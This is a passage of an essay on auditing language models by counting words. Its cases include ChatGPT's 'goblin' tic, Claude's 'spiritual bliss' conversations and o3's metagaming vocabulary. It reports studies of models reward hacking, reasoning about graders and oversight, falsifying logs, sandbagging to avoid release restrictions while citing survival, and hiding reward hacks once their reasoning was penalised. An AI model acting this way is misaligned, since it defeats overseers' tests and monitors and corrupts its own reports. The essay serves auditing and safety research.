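Internet slang is a more serious rival explanation. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that "gremlin" first appeared in the blogger's own chats in November 2024, a year before GPT-5.1, and "goblin" in March 2025. The post connects both words to the social network Tumblr, where people use them to describe themselves, and notes that OpenAI reportedly made deals for Tumblr and Reddit data in 2024. It acknowledges that no public evidence shows whether this data was used to train the models.

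OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT's responses. andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this argument reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture supplies the vocabulary. This is a good objection, since slang belongs to casual conversation and would cluster in playful personalities even without a reward. The blogger Ace Linguist never saw Codex mention a goblin, and suspects that this is due to addressing Codex in an authoritative voice.

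The clustering alone therefore can't rule out slang as the explanation. Slang is a weaker explanation for the change over time, because mentions with the Nerdy personality grew 40-fold between two models released within months of each other. The scores also show that the reward favoured the words. The two accounts are compatible, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes at least occasionally. The model may well have picked up "goblin" from slang before the reward made it common.

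A commenter replying to pants2 suggested that the model uses such metaphors because they are useful. Engineers talk about "gremlins in the machine" because one word conveys hidden, unpredictable complexity, and a model that often explains things might adopt the same shorthand. This could explain why a reward for playful explanations favored goblins in particular. But people who choose the Efficient or Professional personality also need complicated things explained briefly, and the word became rarer in the responses they received. A second commenter wondered whether the word was a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies text as machine-written. It would work very poorly as one, because it appeared mostly in 2.5% of responses.

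### A style, and what it implies for other traits

In November, users had complained about overfamiliarity, which is closer to a disposition than a fondness for one noun is. The goblin count might have measured that overfamiliarity. To find out, OpenAI would have had to check whether the responses that mentioned goblins were also the overfamiliar ones, and whether goblin mentions and overfamiliarity rose and fell together across models. Its account reports neither comparison. It does establish that the model had acquired a playful style and used it where nobody had asked for it.

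Swearing, the other well-documented outlier of 2026, is more closely tied to what the model is doing than the word "goblin", which mainly indicates that the conversation has a playful tone. "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves," Connor Frank told The Economist, as quoted by TechSpot.

More important for an auditor, a reward that OpenAI applied in one narrow setting changed the model's behaviour in others, and nothing in the mechanism restricts it to harmless words. The LessWrong essay *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed only because the side effect was a single noun, which anyone can search for. Other side effects might be a change in how often the model uses its tools, a bias towards certain formats, or misplaced confidence. The essay adds that side effects like these are probably much more common than ones that produce a memorable word. That may be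 true, but we can't estimate how common they are from the goblin case, which became known because it was easy to see.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the goblin case experimentally in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each copy of a model to show one of four behaviours under one of 15 system prompts, then tested it under the others. One behaviour was mentioning goblins in answers to all kinds of questions. Another was reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the tests the model can see but fails hidden ones.

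When training used the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", both behaviours spread, but reward hacking spread almost completely:

| Model | Behaviour | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Goblin mentions | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Goblin mentions | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% |

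Training under a more distinctive prompt, called Playful Mentor, confined the goblins to the training prompt much more effectively. The goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with that prompt than with the others, while the gap for reward hacking was only 18.5 points. So in these models, the behaviour that a word search could find stayed mostly confined to the training prompt, while reward hacking, which has no odd word to search for, spread more easily to other prompts.

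Zhao and colleagues think that a model's "default persona", the helpful assistant it plays when it has no special instructions, also influences its behaviour under other prompts. They use this to explain why behaviour trained under some prompts spreads more than behaviour trained under others. In their account, if a training prompt produces internal activity similar to the default, training changes this shared part and the new behaviour spreads. They measured the distance between each prompt and the default before training. The greater the distance, the less the behaviour tended to spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The strength of the relationship varied between behaviours, so the distance is a rough guide to which training prompts are riskier, but it can't predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

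The Playful Mentor result seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience, since the Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor, yet goblins appeared outside that prompt. But the small models learned from examples written to contain the word, while OpenAI's model learned from a reward and then possibly from its own recycled answers. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the recycling matters. They first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to do so again under other prompts. The gap between the training prompt and the rest shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. This is partly because the model already mentioned goblins everywhere, but the second round also raised the rate about equally across prompts. The goblin training also made sycophancy, when taught afterwards, less confined to its own prompt, and the gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

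The researchers also tested reinforcement learning, which is closer to OpenAI's case. They gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a faulty grader that accepted any test function the model wrote for itself, as long as it ran without an error. The model exploited this in 49.8% of its answers under the prompt used in training, and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade such exploits. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model's default behaviour, the rate fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tested, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy.

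These models are small, and the researchers knew what to measure because they chose the behaviours in advance. A developer looking for an unknown side effect can still use OpenAI's most informative comparison, which was to track a behaviour through training with and without the prompt that earns the reward. For reward hacking, the developer would track the share of solutions that fail hidden tests.

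## Word and emoji counts in conversations between copies of Claude

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations between two copies of the model, with no human participants. Each conversation was 30 turns long. Researchers gave the copies an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on its tests of the two models.

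In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness and the nature of their existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank space. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

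### Averages and the cyclone emoji

Anthropic published one table of 12 words, ranked by average uses per transcript, and another of 12 emoji, ranked by the share of transcripts that contain them. The columns are in different orders, so the two measures are easy to confuse. The dizzy emoji, for example, appeared in 65.5% of transcripts and an average of 29.5 times per transcript. The table below shows some of the words and emoji with the columns in the same order. The last column is calculated from the others.

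| Word or emoji | Transcripts containing it | Average uses per transcript | Most uses in one transcript | That transcript's share of all uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 100% | 95.7 | 553 | 3% |
| "every" | 100% | 67.7 | 423 | 3% |
| "eternal" | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 | 3% |
| Dizzy 💫 | 65.5% | 29.5 | 511 | 9% |
| Folded hands 🙏 | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 | 5% |
| Two hearts 💕 | 19% | 7.2 | 226 | 16% |
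| Cyclone 🌀 | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 | 91% |

The cyclone has the third-highest average of the 12 emoji. But an average of 15.0 over 200 transcripts means about 3,000 uses in total, and one transcript contains 2,725 of them:

2,725 / (15.0 × 200) ≈ 0.91

That is about 90 cyclones per turn, and Anthropic notes that the number is not a typo. The other 199 transcripts contain about 275 cyclones, or 1.4 each. At that average, the cyclone would fall from third place to tenth.

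The presence figure gives a better idea of a typical conversation. The emoji appeared in 33 of the 200 conversations (16.5%) and never in the other 167. Apart from the extreme case, the conversations that contained it had about nine each, so the habit wasn't limited to one conversation.

The average is also a poor basis for comparison with another model. If an auditor resampled whole transcripts, the extreme one would be missing from about 37% of the new samples and would appear at least twice in about 26%. The 95% interval for the average would run from roughly 1 to 40, while the interval for the share of conversations with any cyclones would be about 12% to 22%. If a later model averaged five cyclones per conversation, the auditor couldn't tell whether the habit had grown or shrunk.

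For the words, the average is more useful than presence. No single transcript dominates the total for "consciousness", so its average is reasonably representative. Presence hardly distinguishes the words, because all 12 appear in at least 95% of transcripts. A 30-turn conversation on almost any subject is long enough to include "feel" or "every".

Neither table has a reference corpus, and Anthropic doesn't give the length of the transcripts, so outsiders can't calculate rates per thousand words or tell whether "every" and "always" are outliers. Such words might well be common in claims about cosmic unity, but they might be just as common in any long conversation. The list also omits "the" and "of", which must have been more common than most of the words on it, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which words to leave out.

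"Consciousness" is easier to judge because it appeared more often than "every", which is many times more common in ordinary English. Its rate would be an outlier against almost any general reference, but it might be normal for conversations about the philosophy of mind. In that case, the copies would be unusual in how often they chose that subject, which is best measured by giving other models the same prompts.

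### What the counts added to reading

The researchers had noticed the pattern by reading transcripts. Sam Bowman, who works on safety at Anthropic, and Kyle Fish, who works there on the possible welfare of models, describe this in *Claude Finds God* (2025), an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. They had seen similar transcripts online but assumed that people had used special prompts to produce them. Fish connected copies of Claude with as little steering as possible, sorted the conversations by topic and mood, and spent a night reading them. Nearly all followed the same path. Bowman had been trying to reproduce a different kind of online transcript, full of apocalyptic prophecy. Even with prompts designed to encourage prophecy, he got almost none and kept getting bliss instead.

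The counts then showed how common the vocabulary was, and they can correct a false impression left by reading. The spiral-shaped cyclone emoji appeared in only one in six conversations, while the dizzy emoji appeared in four times as many. The spirals are the most memorable detail, though. The *Asterisk* interview opens with a line of them, Bowman sums up the end result as "mantras and spiral emojis", and one of the system card's main examples is full of them.

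Opus 4 also reached the state when it had a task. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, an auditor puts the model in specific roles, some of them harmful, and looks for misconduct. About 13% of these interactions entered the state within 50 turns, so an empty prompt can't fully explain it.

One of the audits also shows how a word search could fail. The auditor was trying to elicit dangerous reward-seeking, and Opus 4 began by planning darknet nodes and ways to disguise cryptocurrency payments. It ended with the characters for "one", "nothingness" and "emptiness", and a few lines about a gateless gate. Only one of the 24 words and emoji in Anthropic's tables, "word", appears in the published closing passage. A search for the vocabulary of the self-conversations could easily have missed this ending, just as a search for "sorry" missed some refusals in the cybersecurity tests.

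### Explanations of the state

Bowman thinks the blogger Scott Alexander is about right in his explanation that training gives Claude a slight tendency to make conversations warmer and more open-hearted. When two copies talk, each responds to the other's warmth with a little more, and after 50 rounds the result is extreme. Bowman says that even when the copies start on another subject, they reach a natural stopping point, thank each other for the discussion and then start expressing bliss.

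Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that a loop of this kind should become more and more manic, whereas these conversations eventually calm down. Fish agreed that simple reinforcement doesn't predict the sequence, in which the copies move from ordinary discussion of consciousness to wilder speculation, then to manic joy, and finally to near silence. He would have expected ever deeper philosophy if each turn only strengthened the one before. Bowman and Fish also don't know why the conversations follow this tendency rather than one of Claude's many others.

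The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* presents conversational dynamics as the most likely of three explanations. In this explanation, each turn increases some property of the conversation, which reaches its maximum in bliss. The property might be simplicity, self-reference, confidence or the lack of anything to disagree about. "Everything is one", for example, is simple, confident and hard to contradict. If the property is simplicity, the explanation would also answer Collier's objection, because a conversation that keeps getting simpler should end in silence.

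The second explanation is that models prefer bliss and pursue it when there is no user to help. The third is that they have reached some limit. Two identical copies may lose track of which is which, mystical language may be easier to continue when memory is short, or the copies may turn to such language because they can't settle whether they are conscious.

Word counts could help distinguish some of these explanations, but the published totals cover whole conversations, so they don't show the order of events. Counts for each turn would show whether "consciousness" peaks first, then thanks, then emoji. They could also test the proposed properties, since growing simplicity should shorten messages and shrink the vocabulary, while growing confidence should reduce words such as "perhaps". If messages became shorter well before hedging declined, simplicity would be the better candidate.

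Counts would be more informative if researchers also changed the set-up, for example by pairing Opus 4 with a different model. If the state depends on confusion between identical copies, the spiritual vocabulary should mostly disappear. If it depends on mutual warmth, the vocabulary should vary with the partner's warmth. The audits already suggest that confusion between copies isn't necessary, since the auditor had a different role. The much lower rate in the audits fits either explanation, because the model also had something else to do.

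Counting spiritual words can't show whether the model prefers the bliss state, since it could write the same words out of preference or habit. Its choices are better evidence. When Anthropic let the copies end their conversations, they did so after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before any spiritual exchange, emoji or silence. This is evidence against a strong preference for bliss, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that has learned to end conversations politely might stop before it gets close to the state.

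Claude's own description is weaker evidence. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, the model described them as joyous states, if it has experiences at all, and concluded that such interactions should continue. One commenter on the forum post thought this strongly supported the preference explanation. Someone replied that calling a state joyous is different from steering towards it, and that Claude would probably describe many other states that way. Opus 4 also rated practical tasks highly, such as writing a guide to a cheap water filter, and a preference for bliss doesn't explain why the copies never drifted towards those tasks. The reply is more convincing, particularly because Claude may have little ability to observe its own workings.

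### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) repeats the experiment with several models. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, with variations on the prompt "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The set-up was the same for every model, so the models can be compared with one another.

Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview averaged 37 and Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2. The text again gives averages without the number of conversations that contained any emoji. Opus 4.5's average amounts to about 40 emoji in 200 conversations, so roughly 80% or more of its conversations had none. Mythos Preview's average could reflect a moderate number in most conversations or thousands in a few.

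The way the conversations ended is better evidence about the bliss state that Anthropic described in 2025. Long exchanges of celebratory emoji, infinity symbols and affirmations in capital letters appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards, so in this test the state had disappeared.

The total number of emoji would be a poor way to detect that change, because Sonnet 4.6 ended 66% of its conversations by exchanging single emoji, and Opus 4.6 ended 57% that way, without the cosmic celebration. The choice of emoji is more informative. Older models favoured sparkles, stars and infinity signs, while Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used waving hands, thumbs-up signs and smiles. Mythos Preview preferred handshakes, folded hands and symbols from nature. But one symbol can belong to more than one style. Folded hands appeared in 42.5% of Opus 4's conversations in the first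 study and are also typical of Mythos Preview.

The topics changed too, but less than the labels suggest. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An online summary, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, puts Opus 4 at about 35%. The prompts were not identical, but the word "consciousness" appeared in every Opus 4 transcript in the first study, so its presence is a poor guide to the main topic.

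Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, most commonly about the model's own experience. It typically opened by asking the other copy for an unrehearsed description of its experience. This subject is close to consciousness, so a falling count for the word "consciousness" could reflect a change in vocabulary and tone while the model kept discussing its own experience.

The conversations also remained repetitive. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies ended up repeatedly discussing their inability to finish. Anthropic found that all the models lacked direction when they weren't given a goal. Some pairs invented a small task to do together, but the structure faded within a few turns.

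Mythos Preview sometimes ended up replying in emoji even when it wasn't talking to another copy of itself. When a user repeatedly sent only "hi", it made up increasingly elaborate stories over 50 to 100 turns, and its replies eventually shrank to one or two emoji or just "hi". This suggests that a model's replies can shrink this way simply because the other side adds nothing new, even without a spiritual theme or an identical partner.

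The decline in cosmic emoji was therefore real, but mainly a change in style. The most likely cause is training. Opus 4.5 was the first Opus model in the generation without the bliss ending, and also the first for which Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) was a large part of training. But successive models differ in many other ways, and Bowman had already warned that comparisons between earlier Claude models were far from controlled experiments.

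A model may also express a tendency less because training has discouraged it from doing so. In its automated audits, Anthropic uses other models to score "spiritual behavior", meaning unprompted prayer, mantras and spiritual proclamations about the cosmos. Mythos Preview scored lower than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers this an improvement in general behaviour, but is concerned that the lower score may reflect suppression of expressions relevant to the model's welfare. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz raises a related concern about a later model, arguing that its answers to welfare questions look like the result of training on how to answer them.

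Counting repeated phrases is a limited way to check for stock answers. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 about its circumstances, 54% of its answers opened with "This is a question I". With Mythos Preview, no five-word sequence appeared in more than 8% of answers. Anthropic treats this as one reason for slightly more confidence in what the model says about itself. But training could also teach a model to express the same view in many ways, and phrase counts wouldn't reveal that.

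Later in 2026, Anthropic published system cards with no section on conversations between copies, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and for Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 card still reports scores for spiritual behaviour, from about 3,200 audits. But the audits are less sensitive to this state than open-ended conversation, since Opus 4 reached it in about 13% of its audits but in most of its conversations with a copy of itself.

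## Odd words in the written reasoning of models in training

Most of the counts so far come from finished models. A developer can also count words during training by saving copies of the model at intervals (checkpoints) and giving each copy the same tests. If a word becomes much more common between two checkpoints, the cause is probably in the training between them.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) did this for OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing before it answers. They followed part of the reinforcement learning that made o3 more capable, before any safety training. Many of their test scenarios came from earlier work with Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour.

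### Reasoning about the grader

Schoen and Nitishinskaya say a model is metagaming when it reasons about grading or oversight outside the scenario in its prompt. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. The Impossible Coding Task scenario tests whether a model will falsely report success on a programming job it can't complete. In it, o3 speculated that hidden tests might run after it submitted its work, and considered what they would check.

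Metagaming is broader than awareness of being tested. A model can reason about a monitor without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards. The researchers needed a broad definition because o3 often used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably. In Log Falsification, a scenario that tempts the model to alter records of readings above a permitted limit, o3 referred to both while guessing how its answer would be scored. One guess was that the score might depend on certain keywords. This is a problem for audits that count words, because a model that expects a word search can choose other words.

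At the start of this part of training, o3 stated that it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests. By the end, it did so in 20.6%, although the training included no alignment scenarios. On tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in general, as measured by an LLM classifier, rose on both kinds of test.

In Log Falsification, the share of transcripts with metagaming grew steadily while the number of reasoning tokens per transcript stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't explain the growth there.

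Another comparison rules out a mere habit of mentioning tests. In a scenario called Sandbagging QA, o3 answers questions after learning that a score above a threshold will block its release, which gives it a reason to sandbag, or deliberately do badly. The researchers also ran a version without that reason, in which a score below the threshold blocks release. In both versions, o3 learns that it is being evaluated, so a mere habit should have become more common in both. Reasoning about the evaluation became more common only in the first.

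o3 did not become much better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it directly. They think it may instead have become more inclined to raise the subject. That would be a change in disposition, which is what an auditor hopes to detect.

### Words that changed meaning

Some of o3's words for oversight were unexpected, such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". These words were rare at the early checkpoints and became more common later. They also came to refer more often to something outside the scenario that might observe or score the model. The researchers tracked this change by sorting uses of these words, and of "reward", by whether they referred to something inside or outside the scenario.

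A plain count does not measure changes in how a word is used. Suppose "scoreboard" appears 10 times at an early checkpoint and 40 times at a later one, and the share of uses about outside scoring grows from 20% to 75%. The total count rises fourfold, but the number of uses about outside scoring rises fifteenfold, from 2 to 30.

Finding these words took extensive manual review. To find lexical outliers, the researchers compared the frequency of each word in the reasoning with its frequency in general web text. "Disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" stood out. These words sometimes appear in degenerate reasoning, where the text breaks down into repetition or nonsense. In earlier work on o3, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in web text. Even if only one in ten million words on the web is "overshadow", at that rate it would be about one in every 170 words of o3's reasoning.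 It was more common in answers to science questions than in tests for scheming, so it was a poor sign of deception.

Ranking words by their over-representation ratio put the least informative ones first. "Scoreboard" is an ordinary word that is common online, so it can acquire a new meaning without reaching an extreme ratio. An earlier checkpoint given the same prompts is a better reference than web text, because it would reveal a moderate rise in a word's use. Someone would still have to read a sample of uses from each checkpoint to notice that the meaning had changed.

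The same happened with a proper name, "Redwood". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. The evaluation group METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but wrongly attributed it to Redwood. In the o3 study, the model seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. Across the five scenarios the researchers examined most closely, it wrote the name more often than "OpenAI". The rate varied by scenario and reached about 0.35 uses per 1,000 reasoning tokens.

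Some of these uses came up when o3 was recalling similar tasks that it may have invented. The count is therefore a reasonable rough measure of how much o3 was thinking about tests, deception or alignment, but a poor measure of how often it believed that Redwood had set the test. It also doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya chose the five scenarios for technical reasons and metagaming is far rarer in live traffic.

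### Whether the odd words do any work

Researchers and users disagree about whether words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "marinade" help o3 reach an answer or are leftovers of training.

The odd words may be leftovers from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. When a correct answer earns a reward, training makes the whole transcript more likely, including parts that contributed nothing. If o3 lapses into repetition on a hard problem, recovers and then gets the right answer, it becomes slightly more prone to repetition.

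o3's own attempts to interpret the words fit this account. When a user asked it to think about a phrase made of eight of them until it worked out the meaning, it treated the phrase as a word puzzle. It then fell into a loop in which it wrote the same 14 words 14 times. It is hard to see what those 196 words could have added to the answer.

But some of the odd words obey grammar and make sense. In one transcript, o3 wrote that a developer's instruction "overshadows" a user's, apparently meaning that it takes priority. "Marinade" is harder to interpret. In one published set of transcripts, 100 of its 114 uses were in the same four-word phrase. The phrase might have a function, or the model might have just fallen into repeating it. Either way, an auditor should treat those 100 uses as one habit rather than 100 pieces of evidence.

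A user tested o3's odd words by putting them into a request for a Sudoku puzzle. o3 ignored them and went ahead with the puzzle. When the user replaced them with other out-of-place words, such as "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer", o3 commented on them and they influenced its reasoning. The user tentatively concluded that o3 treats its own odd words as padding, which slightly changes its internal activity without carrying meaning.

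This test is weak evidence. When a second user repeated it with the same "glitch" prompt, o3 mentioned the strange words only once, in a remark about wanting a "more glitchy feel". o3 also had a better reason to respond to the "glitch" words than to words like "disclaim", because a glitch is a plausible theme for a puzzle and "disclaim" is not. The second user then tried close substitutes for the odd words, such as "renounce" for "disclaim" and "sauce" for "marinade", which o3 mentioned briefly and misread. Neither user reported enough repetitions to separate a real difference from chance, and both saw only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out o3's comments on the words.

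A more fundamental problem is that the words were in the user's message, and a model might ignore "marinade" there but still use it in its own reasoning. A better experiment would remove the words from the reasoning, let the model continue, and compare its accuracy. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites an experiment of this kind by Jose (2025), in which removing illegible passages considerably reduced performance. That is evidence that some strange text is useful, although critics suspect that badly configured servers produced part of the text. Deletion also shortens the reasoning, so a control should replace the passages with neutral text of the same length.

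The two groups of words may have different origins. A researcher who worked on the o3 transcripts later reported that long repetitive strings were much rarer before o3's safety training, and concluded that safety training had caused most of them. But "watchers" and "scoreboard" had already changed meaning before that training. So the leftovers explanation may well account for the loops but not for the vocabulary for oversight.

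### Does reinforcement learning produce odd language by default?

Some commenters regard o3 as an exception. They argue that strange vocabulary can't be necessary for good performance, because many models from other companies are more capable and still reason in fairly ordinary English. Others reply that those companies may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable. Outsiders usually can't check this, so the readable models are weak evidence for either side.

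Sullivan and Koller approach the question mathematically. They define language drift as a model's average distance from human writing:

LD(π) = E over prompts x of D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

Here P(· | x) gives the probability of each combination of reasoning and answer in human language, and π(· | x) gives the model's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the two match and large when the model gives very low probability to text that people would write.

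They then consider training that rewards only a correct final answer. The expected reward is the average probability of the correct answer y:

π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x, z) × π(z | x)

The sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning z. The reward depends only on the total, so the model earns the same reward whether it reaches y through clear English or nonsense. The reasoning can therefore drift without limit. Supervised fine-tuning limits drift because it penalises the model for giving low probability to the example texts, including their reasoning.

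Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. They take this to mean that readable reasoning may reduce performance. But the theorem doesn't isolate reasoning, because their measure of drift also covers answers. A model that wrote perfect English and always gave the best answer would have infinite drift, since people sometimes give other answers. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the extra drift can come entirely from the answers. They also don't establish how much a realistic limit would reduce the reward.

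Their experiments are more informative about practice. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning, using five random seeds for each. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they showed other models the first part of it without the question and had them guess the trained model's final answer.

Reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow than fine-tuning did for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, but not for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. The other two had to learn a mostly new skill. Sullivan and Koller conclude that odd language is a side effect of learning to solve unfamiliar problems. The results fit that explanation, but they come from three small models and one dataset. The fine-tuned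 models had also learned from worked solutions written for people, which probably made their reasoning easier to follow.

For Llama and Gemma, copies trained by reinforcement learning with different seeds were also worse at following one another's reasoning than the fine-tuned copies were. The reasoning seems to have drifted differently in each run. If larger models behave the same way, an auditor can't rely on a list of suspicious words from o3 to check another model, even one with the same training data.

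### Reasoning in other scripts

A change of script is much easier to count than a change of meaning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, which found that 0.55% of this coding model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script. That is about 34 times the share for GPT-5, which was 0.016%. The share for a version of GPT-5.2 was 0.012%.

Apollo found that the foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentence around them, and that the model's rate of covert deception was low and similar to GPT-5's. These results don't support the suspicion that the model had started to hide its thoughts. Apollo did find cases in which the model underperformed on purpose, sometimes while reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. A search for foreign scripts would not have found that phrase, because it is in plain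 English.

The foreign words were also more frequent when the reasoning fell into loops, so a few transcripts may account for most of them. If all transcripts were equally long and one in 20 consisted of loops with 10% non-Latin tokens, those transcripts alone would make the overall share 0.5%. Counting the transcripts with at least one foreign word, separately for looping and normal reasoning, would show whether the words are widespread.

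Research on other models offers a more ordinary explanation. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces the mixing of English and Chinese mainly to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and finds more mixing on harder questions. When the researchers forced a model to reason in one language, it solved fewer problems from MATH500, a math benchmark. They call the mixing a deliberate strategy, which goes beyond the evidence. The model may have done worse simply because the restriction kept it from reasoning in its usual way.

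The gains elsewhere are small. In tests of a multilingual model, *x1* (2026) reports a net benefit of 0.26% on one mathematics benchmark for answers with more language mixing than before, and 0.21% for answers with less. Sullivan and Koller also note that bilingual people often switch languages, so mixing may not count as drift from human language.

A rise in non-Latin script is a good reason to look for a change in training or, when the characters make no sense in context, a software fault, but it doesn't imply deception. It also makes English word searches less complete, because they miss cases where a model replaces "cheat" or "grader" with a Chinese word of the same meaning. An auditor who sees such a rise should translate the reasoning before searching it, or at least add the equivalent words to the search.

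### When a count falls

Between the last checkpoint of the capability training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied and the released o3, metagaming almost disappeared from Log Falsification. In other scenarios it hardly changed or became more common. They give these figures for the share of transcripts:

| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
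|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The fall in Log Falsification came with a fall in misbehaviour, which seems encouraging, but the researchers could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to act honestly for the right reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. Either would produce the same figures. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by varying how likely oversight seems. If o3 is honest only because it suspects that someone is checking, it should falsify more records when the scenario gives it strong reason to think that nobody is.

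The table also shows that metagaming and misbehaviour are only loosely connected. At the late checkpoint, 95.2% of the Log Falsification transcripts contained a misaligned action but only 54.9% contained metagaming, so at least 40.3% contained a misaligned action without metagaming. Even a perfect detector of metagaming would have missed at least 42% of the transcripts with misaligned actions. In Sandbagging QA, by contrast, at least 93% of the transcripts with metagaming contained no misaligned action.

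Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which reward hacking increased while words related to it declined. The run was separate from any production model, and the training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

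These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose the model made 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, assuming that hacks grew as fast as the features associated with them:

Unmentioned hacks: 100 × 0.112 ≈ 11, then 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

Mentioned hacks: 100 × 0.888 ≈ 89, then 126 × 0.636 ≈ 80

Unmentioned hacks would have grown about fourfold, while mentioned hacks fell by only 10%. The word count fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned. A developer who counted only the words would have concluded that the training was working.

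In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the frequency of words about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline, although Google compared only two runs. Developers can avoid direct pressure by never penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but training the model to sound honest in its answers may still change the words it uses when it reasons, because the same parameters produce both.

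## Overused words across many models

Goblins and cyclone emoji drew attention because they were strange, but ordinary models overuse hundreds of words that attract little notice. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, by having each complete 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 from their first halves. The Base version had been trained only to predict text, while the Instruct version had also been trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base, and 813 of these were also more common in its text than in the real second halves.

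The true number is probably lower, because the test treats every use of a word as independent. "Radar" rose by 2,590% because several of the abstracts were about radar and Base's text didn't stay on that subject. Of the top 19 words on the published list, 14 had a rate of 0.6 per million in Base's text, which is one or two uses in 2.3 million words.

Juzek and Ward didn't test whether any of these words is associated with a change in behaviour, so the share that reflects more than style is unknown. It is unlikely to be large, because if one in ten of the 814 words came from a separate hidden disposition, this small model would have about 80 such dispositions.

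### Fingerprints and the choice of human text

Paech and colleagues summarize each model's habits in a "slop fingerprint", which lists the 120 words, 40 two-word phrases and 40 three-word phrases with the highest ratios to human text. These are some of the ratios for 2,000 pieces of fiction by Google's gemma-3-12b:

| Word or phrase | Frequency relative to human text |
|---|---|
| "Elara" | 85,513 times |
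| "unsettlingly" | 3,833 times |
| "shimmered" | 2,882 times |
| "heart hammered ribs" | 1,192 times |
| "voice trembling slightly" | 731 times |

The phrases look clipped because the program deletes words such as "against" and "her" before counting.

The sentence pattern "It's not X, it's Y" reached only 6.3 times the human rate. But a common pattern with a low ratio can add more repetition than a rare word with a high one. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) found "one of the most" 2,787 times in eight million words of model text and 870 times in the same amount of human text. The ratio is only 3.2, but the difference is about 1,900 uses.

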